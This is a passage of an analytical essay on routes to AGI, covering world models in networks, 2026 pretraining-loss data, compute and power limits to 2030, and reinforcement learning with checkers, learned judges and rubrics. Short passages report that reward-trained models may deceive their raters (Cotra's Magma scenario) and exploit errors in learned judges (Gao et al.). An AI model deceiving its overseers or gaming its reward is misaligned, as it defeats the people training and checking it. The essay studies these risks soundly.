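A common objection is that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it has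 no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns only from the form of language has no access to what the language is about.

How the models work raises the same doubt. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* asks how to reconcile models' erratic brilliance with their ordinary inner workings, given that larger models have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked while keeping essentially the same design. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, denies that language models are brilliant, pointing to the many ways they go wrong.

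Gwern replied that if a model could predict every piece of text as well as a person could, including dialogues, maths lessons and questions about ice cream, the understanding it supposedly lacked would make no difference to its predictions. This argument applies only to such a model, and none exists. Stronger replies are based on examining real networks to see whether learning to predict text has produced knowledge of what the symbols stand for.

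In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in millions of games of the board game Othello, given only as lists of squares. The training data did not describe the board or the rule that a move can flip the opponent's discs. The network learned to predict legal moves almost every time, and Li's team could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, even when no real game could have reached it. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which would not do this. Training it to predict moves had also taught it something about the board, because the position of the discs determines which moves are legal.

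But a network can predict very well with a bad model of its world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and nearly all the turns it gave were valid. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions included streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others. Closing 1% of the streets and forcing detours cut the network's success rate from almost 100% to about 67%.

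These experiments rule out the strongest version of the objection, that prediction can never produce anything beyond surface patterns. They also count against treating low error as proof that the underlying model is sound. For a route to AGI, the practical question is whether the defects shrink as the error falls, since most definitions of AGI depend on what a system can do. A model that could tell the islander how to fight off the bear would meet such a definition whether or not Bender and Koller thought it understood the word "stick". Today's models also learn from images and from running code, which the octopus could not do.

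### The loss data of 2026

The leading AI companies kept their models' losses, which measure how well the models predict text, secret until OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to the tokens it expects and long codes to the ones it doesn't.

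The test material is code from OpenAI's own codebase, held back from training so that no model could have memorised it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, perplexity, the effective number of equally likely options for each token, fell from 2.7 to 2.1. These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, since they come from different text divided into different tokens.

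Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models by date and fitted two straight lines. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls about as much in six months as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The standard scaling laws predict the opposite. On a fixed curve, each doubling of computation removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor, so steady growth in computation reduces the loss by less and less. To make the loss drop seven times as fast, a company that had been tripling its computation every year would have to multiply it by at least 3^7, or about 2,200, every year, and no company can buy chips at that pace. Either OpenAI moved to a much better curve, or something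 is odd about one of the two periods.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the first period is the odd one. gw says OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, the company could then use its accumulated computing power in several quick steps. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

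OpenAI's data fit this account quite well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which suggests that making models larger still lowered loss when OpenAI did it. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, which is far less dramatic than a sevenfold acceleration.

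But a backlog at one company would not explain a similar drop at another. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a leading author of the first scaling laws for language models, published his company's losses too. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their numbers. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the loss of Anthropic's unreleased November model is also sharply lower, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That points to better methods more than to enormous training runs, and AI assistance with the research may be one reason the methods improved. However, a single unreleased model is weak evidence for a trend.

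The measurement could also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend but does not rule it out. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort comparisons between those two models but should not produce a bend in 2026. A more awkward possibility is that the newer models trained on more code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust, and increasing it would improve scores on a test made entirely of code more than scores on a test of general prediction.

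Even if loss really is falling faster, it is hard to predict what abilities will result. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where each prediction is, on average, about as uncertain as a coin toss. This extrapolates a trend without a reason to expect anything in particular at that point. Yudkowsky commented on the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

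Loss also does not capture much of the recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan thinks a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but no maximum.

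Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* supports the idea that learning to predict text only partly explains AI systems' abilities. Progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up around when developers introduced reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on longer computation for each answer. Progress on the fourth, based on unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, did not speed up.

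Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show that a very capable model could in principle score badly at predicting text. A brilliant model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that other kinds of training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, building such a researcher would not require the strong form of Gwern's scaling hypothesis to be true. Learning to predict text would only have to supply a foundation for the later training, and OpenAI and Anthropic may already have one.

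## Whether computation, data and efficiency can keep growing

Pretraining improved because developers kept increasing computation, data, and the efficiency of their algorithms. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest explicit argument that this growth will continue and keep improving AI systems. Their safety plan depends on this argument because they designed the plan for AGI that comes from present methods.

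### DeepMind's six claims

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly. Their two examples of something outside it are human minds copied into software and systems that make very little use of learning. They address two objections, that progress will stall and that a different paradigm will replace the current one, and answer each with three claims. They consider only the period up to 2030.

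Writers who reject the claim that AI progress is hitting a wall argue first that long-run progress has come from computation, data and efficiency, which they consider strongly supported. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. General methods that could use more computation also overtook specialised ones in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

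The second claim is that the inputs can plausibly keep growing at these rates for five years. Shah and colleagues think the evidence for this is solid, but it is much stronger for computation, which a detailed feasibility study supports, than for efficiency, which they admit is hard to forecast. On efficiency, they say only that they see no clear sign of a break in the trend.

Third, they claim that this growth will keep producing meaningful gains in ability. They base this on the track record, in which they find "reasonable support", with some uncertainty. This claim is not enough to establish a route to AGI, because meaningful gains could still stop well short of it.

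The other three claims are about rival paradigms. The fourth is that present methods have a large head start in money and expertise. The cost of training a frontier system grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and companies have bought chips and hired people to suit the methods they already use. The fifth is that nobody has much incentive to fund riskier, slower research while those methods still work. Shah and colleagues mention the counterargument that the rising cost of scaling makes a cheaper alternative more attractive. The sixth is that no mature alternative shows similar promise. They concede that this isn't decisive, since science has had many paradigm shifts and they can't know about everything under development.

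They also say that if they were wrong and progress stalled, much of their research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If another paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their whole approach. The fifth claim suggests that a stall could lead to a new paradigm, because researchers would lose their main reason for sticking with present methods and a great many would start looking for alternatives.

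### How large a training run could be by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues in 2024, examines whether training computation can keep growing fourfold a year. That is faster than solar capacity, mobile phone use or human genome sequencing grew at their peaks. If this growth continued, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Sevilla's team estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

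| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | A minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

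Latency limits training because signals take time to pass through a network's layers and back, and each training step can start only after the previous one finishes. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond some point this helps little.

Sevilla's team concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably possible. However, the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall short of what it would need, so a shortage of any one of them could prevent it. The team expected power to run short first, then chips.

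They estimated the power by scaling up from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much computation. They expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which would spread the work over more time. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were using around 20 gigawatts at the time.

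By late 2026, developers were building fast enough to keep the target achievable. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may well have used more. Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

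New data centres give an idea of how large training runs could become. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes a site in Texas where builders began clearing land in May 2024. The site was probably fully running by November 2026. It uses 824 megawatts and has the computing power of about a million H100s. If the whole site trained one model for nine months at 30% of its peak speed, it would perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. Meta's Hyperion should have the power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so it could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP on the same assumptions. That is a quarter of the 2030 target, which would leave three years for the remaining fourfold increase. But a company would be reluctant to devote a whole site to one model for nine months, because it also needs chips for experiments and customers.

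Sustaining the recent growth rate will be harder than reaching the target. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If both trends continued, the largest training run's share of the world's chips would double every year.

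According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a cluster matching all the AI chips then in use could have done a run 100 times the size of Grok 4 in about 100 days. By that measure, Grok 4 took 1% of the world's capacity. If that share doubled every year for five more years, it would reach about a third. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Sevilla's team considered would need only about 4% of capacity by then. So there are probably enough chips for that run, but not for training runs to keep growing fivefold a year far into the 2030s.

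Developers have also increased computation by training models for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, and that frontier models' training will reach that length around 2027.

### Power lines and money

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) gives about 485 for 2025. AI's share of the increase, roughly three quarters, averages 44 gigawatts, which is seven times what the 2030 training run would need.

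The world should have enough electricity, but it may not be available where developers want to build. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that developers will not complete all of them. The IEA also points to shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. In 2024, Sevilla's team identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks in chip supply.

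Money could run short before electricity does. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so six gigawatts would cost about $230 billion. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than the computation used in training, because each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was quadrupling each year. At that rate, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed what their operations brought in by the third quarter. Companies in that position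 must draw on savings, borrow, or raise more money from shareholders.

Shah and colleagues think spending on computation might keep growing, because wages make up more than half of the world's output and the reward for automating that work would be enormous. But investors will want to see that each larger model is worth its cost before they pay for the next, so growth in computation depends on the gains in ability that it produces. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects growth to continue until 2030 but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

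### Counting the orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used these trends to forecast AGI in a widely read 2024 essay, Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner's method is to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computation for the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and so was algorithmic efficiency. Half an order of magnitude is 10^0.5, or about 3.16. A model trained with 3.16 times the computation, using algorithms that need 3.16 times less of it, has ten times the effective compute:

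3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 10 per year

10^4 = 10,000 over four years

Aschenbrenner's best guess for the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, was higher, at a factor of about 100,000. The extra factor of ten roughly corresponds to the difference between a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which he calls very likely, and one costing more than $100 billion, which he calls plausible.

The yearly rates have held up well. Epoch AI estimates that computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. The two could slow together, though, because companies pay for chips and algorithm research out of the same budgets. If computation grew only as fast as chip supply, at 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year.

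The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is from effective compute to the ability to do a job. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of the same size to produce something like an expert. That would be AGI as the essay defines it, a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. But school years don't measure ability in equal steps, so even if a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute took models from preschool to high school, that gives no reason to think the same increase would take them from high school to a research job.

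The comparison also relies heavily on exams, on which GPT-4 did better than most high-school students. Aschenbrenner concedes that it had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and could not work on a project alone for a day. He calls such defects "hobbles" and expects developers to remove them. There was some evidence for this in 2024. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4's base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better training and tools later raised the score to nearly 40%.

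To work like a remote colleague, a model would also have to learn how a workplace operates, use a computer as people do, and think about one problem for weeks. Aschenbrenner estimated that models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, whereas months of thought would take millions. A researcher had found that in the board game Hex, about 16 times more computation during play could replace ten times more in training. If language models followed a similar rule, using 10,000 times more computation for reasoning would improve results as much as using about 1,000 times more for training. They may well not, because most jobs lack the fixed rules and clear winner of Hex.

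Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the improvements needed to turn a model that does well on tests into one that does a job well are hard to measure on the same scale as computation and efficiency. His forecast therefore relies on measured trends for the growth in effective compute, but only on examples and analogies for these improvements.

Models have since become much better at using computers and working for long periods. But when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. The test reflects only one organisation's standard, and Aschenbrenner's forecast has another year to run. Still, the result shows that a model can have the best test scores and not be ready for an office job.

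### The sceptical majority

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of researchers who answered a survey thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The survey was part of a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Twenty-four experienced AI researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

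This is good evidence that the field did not regard scaling as a sure thing. It is weaker evidence against Shah and colleagues, because their paradigm includes new algorithms as well as larger models. A respondent could agree with all six of their claims and still think that scaling alone would fail.

One argument for doubting that growth can continue is that developers are running out of text. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" because of this. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public copy of much of the web, contains about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens if data and model size grew in the same proportions as for Chinchilla. Developers can reuse text, but after about 16 repetitions a model learns almost nothing more from it.

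Sevilla's team thought there would probably be enough data. They estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, expected that to grow by half by 2030, and thought images, audio and video might triple the total supply of data. Their range for data is so wide partly because it is uncertain how much of this would be useful for training.

Patel and Han's experiments with newer text collections suggest that better data can also partly make up for a shortage. Another option is for models to generate their own practice material. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned by imitating expert games, then surpassed the best human players by playing millions of games against itself. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered finding an equivalent for language models a key unsolved problem.

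The other common argument is that returns are diminishing. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that researchers saw shrinking returns on the billions going into data centres. The scaling laws do predict smaller and smaller reductions in loss, and each new frontier model costs far more than the last.

Once a model has reached a given level, however, matching it soon becomes much cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Rates vary a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. An ability that is at first too expensive for ordinary use may therefore soon become affordable, though the sceptics are concerned with the cost of reaching the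 next level, which these figures do not measure.

The sceptics' case has weakened considerably since the survey. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The second result is particularly striking because in 2025 Shah and colleagues cited an earlier version of ARC-AGI as a test of the ability to learn new things on the spot, and Cotra had expected AI to lag far behind people in that ability for a long time.

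Respondents who expected progress to stall by now were wrong, but those who thought larger pretraining runs would not be enough may still be right, because much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer. Shah and colleagues count those methods as part of the current paradigm, so on their view the improvement strengthens their third claim, the least certain of their three responses to the idea that progress will hit a wall.

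## Training models to solve problems by trial and error

Reinforcement learning has worked best on verifiable tasks, whose results software can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass tests.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an influential recipe in January 2025 with its model R1. The training software takes a maths problem and has the pretrained model write 16 attempts at it. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The software then scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

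score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones slightly less likely. If only one attempt is correct, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

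The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky attempt full of mistakes counts as much as a sound one. Over many thousands of problems, though, sound methods turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training makes the model more likely to use them. When all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model already solves occasionally.

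DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began rechecking its own steps for errors, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and a tidy format.

### Why longer reasoning helps

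Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known one.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to give the product of 47 and 86 immediately, it must do all the work in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add two numbers it has already written. Longer reasoning gives the model more passes and somewhere to keep intermediate results. The model can also detect a contradiction and start again.

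Another way to spend computation is to make several attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Somebody still has to find a correct attempt among the 20, which is easy with a checker and may be very hard without one. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 12%.

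### The route as risk writers described it in 2022

Two years before o1, Cotra described a similar route to transformative AI, called "human feedback on diverse tasks". In the scenario, a fictional company called Magma builds a model, Alex, that sees a computer screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. Alex first learns to predict and to imitate what people do on computers. Magma then gives it a huge variety of tasks and rewards it based on people's judgements and automatic measures of the results.

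Training on many different tasks is supposed to make the model general. A model trained on one task can get by on narrow tricks, but no single trick works for thousands of tasks, so training should favour broad skills such as planning and learning quickly. Gwern's argument about text prediction is similar, except that here the model learns from rewards instead of text. Cotra assumed that the method would scale far enough and spent most of the essay on the danger. A model trained this way learns to do whatever earns the highest reward, which will sometimes mean deceiving the people who give the rewards.

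Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann described much the same route in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also from 2022. A developer pretrains one large network, then trains it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks. The reward comes from a second network that has learned to predict human judgements. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expected better designs, more scale and better training tasks to make such a system far more capable than the models of the time.

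Both accounts were broadly correct, but they gave human feedback a large role, while the best-documented gains since 2024 have come from automatic checkers. This matters because human feedback was supposed to extend the method to tasks with no answer key.

### The need for a criterion of success

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the underlying problem in *God & Golem, Inc.* in 1964. He discussed a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that had learned to beat its author. The program could learn this because draughts has an objective criterion of success, and it could compare its play with the results. Mueller, a critic of warnings about AGI, made the point again in 2025.

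The objection is that trial and error can only improve a system relative to some measure of success. In chess the measure is winning, and in mathematics it is a valid proof. Both are clear, and a computer can apply them millions of times. Much human work has no such measure. A company's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, for reasons nobody can work out, and people disagree about what makes a good law or a worthwhile research question. A machine could therefore teach itself chess and proofs but would have nothing to learn from in open-ended work, which a general intelligence must also be able to do. If engineers supply a substitute measure, the machine will get better at meeting that measure, which may not make it better at the work itself.

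In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more modest claim, about what has happened so far. They see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", but they also take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly.

Their main evidence comes from an experiment they ran with others. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for the model, plus computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

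The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Good feedback was evidently not enough to get them to start again, even though they finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent. However, none of this feedback was used to train them.

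Two papers from the same date can show a gap, but not that it is growing. The closest evidence of a trend comes from the three measures of ability on which Epoch AI found a speed-up. Reasoning models improved on them two to three times as fast as other models. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check.

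WeirdML V2, the measure that did not speed up, only partly fits the objection, because software scores its tasks automatically too, by how accurately the model's program classifies data. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Epoch AI also suggests that developers haven't aimed their training at its unusual format, which allows no outside tools. Progress may therefore depend as much on what developers choose to train for as on whether a clear score exists. Success at one checkable task also doesn't guarantee success at another. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

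### Judges, rubrics and transfer

One reply to Wiener is that nobody has to write the criterion down. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. People compared about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People often recognise good work that they can't define, so the method could in principle work for essays, designs and business plans.

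However, a learned judge makes mistakes, and training against it will lead a model to exploit them. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against a learned judge and measured the results with a second, larger judge, whose scores they treated as correct. As training went on, the first judge's score kept rising, while the second's rose and then fell. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided learned judges when it trained R1-Zero.

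Rubrics try to make judgement more reliable by splitting it into small questions. Bingran You, Wenjun Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, use them to grade research papers that agents write. The physicist who contributed each task sets out what a good paper must do, and a reviewing model checks it against the agent's paper, code and records. Some criteria are essential, and failing any of them means a score of zero. Each of the others has a weight from 1 to 10 and a mark of 0, 1 or 2. A paper that gets 1 on a criterion of weight 10 and 2 on a criterion of weight 5 scores

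(10 × 1 + 5 × 2) / (2 × 15) = 67%

The number comes from an evaluation, but a developer could use a similar one as a reward in training. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues did this in 2025, and on medical questions, training with their rubrics produced a better model than training with a single overall rating.

It is less clear how far to trust such grades. When Bingran You and colleagues had the reviewing model grade the physicists' own papers, the papers averaged 96.2%, so good work does score highly under the rubrics. Another reviewing model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded models from its own family more leniently. In a similar physics benchmark, *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), five experts agreed with the automated grader on 81.8% of selected judgements.

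An error rate of 18% may be tolerable for comparing models, because some of the errors cancel out, but it is more worrying in training. Gao's experiment suggests that if the grader consistently accepts a certain kind of bad argument, reinforcement learning will produce more of them.

The other reply is that open-ended work may not need its own measure of success if skills transfer from tasks that have one. A model that learns to check its steps in algebra might also check them in a legal argument. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training two copies of a model only on mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. Their tests were mostly benchmarks with definite answers, so they are better evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to work that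 is hard to grade.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Transfer would matter less if reinforcement learning could only bring out abilities that models had already gained in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning beat the pretrained models they had started from. With a hundred or more, the pretrained models often solved more of the problems, in one comparison by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue's team concluded that the training made good reasoning more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could ever solve.

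Some of those extra successes were probably luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an AIME answer as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, the models trained by reinforcement stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed.

Longer and more varied training can also produce results that sharpening does not explain. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that it had failed on every attempt before the training. It improved least where it had already been strong.

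The cleanest experiment comes from Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who invented functions that alter a string of text and gave them meaningless names, so that they couldn't have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. The model could then solve combinations of three or more. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. At least in this artificial setting, reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill, which was to combine skills it already had.

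In another controlled experiment at the end of 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues found two limits on reinforcement learning. It extended a model's abilities only when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, which fits how this training works, since a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. The gains carried over to new contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little relevant material.

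So the sharpening view is too strong as a general rule, but pretraining does limit where trial-and-error training can start. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. In practice, the difference between sharpening existing abilities and teaching new ones can matter less than it seems. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to nine in ten makes it useful to nearly everyone, including people who can't tell which attempt is right.

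### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computation on average. For 42% of the problems there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step.

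*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

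These results are consistent with Wiener's objection, since a machine can check a proof, but they do count against the idea that checkable tasks produce only mechanical skill. djbinder finds that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that the models simply tried vast numbers of candidates until one broke a conjecture. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his own favourite technique in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that have almost nothing in common.

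It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning contributed to the breakthroughs. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss links them to a model that was also much better at predicting text, so pretraining and reinforcement learning had probably both improved.

A checker such as Lean also covers only part of what mathematicians do. It can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people chose the 4,000 problems, and a correct proof is not necessarily useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them.

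### From calculation to research in physics

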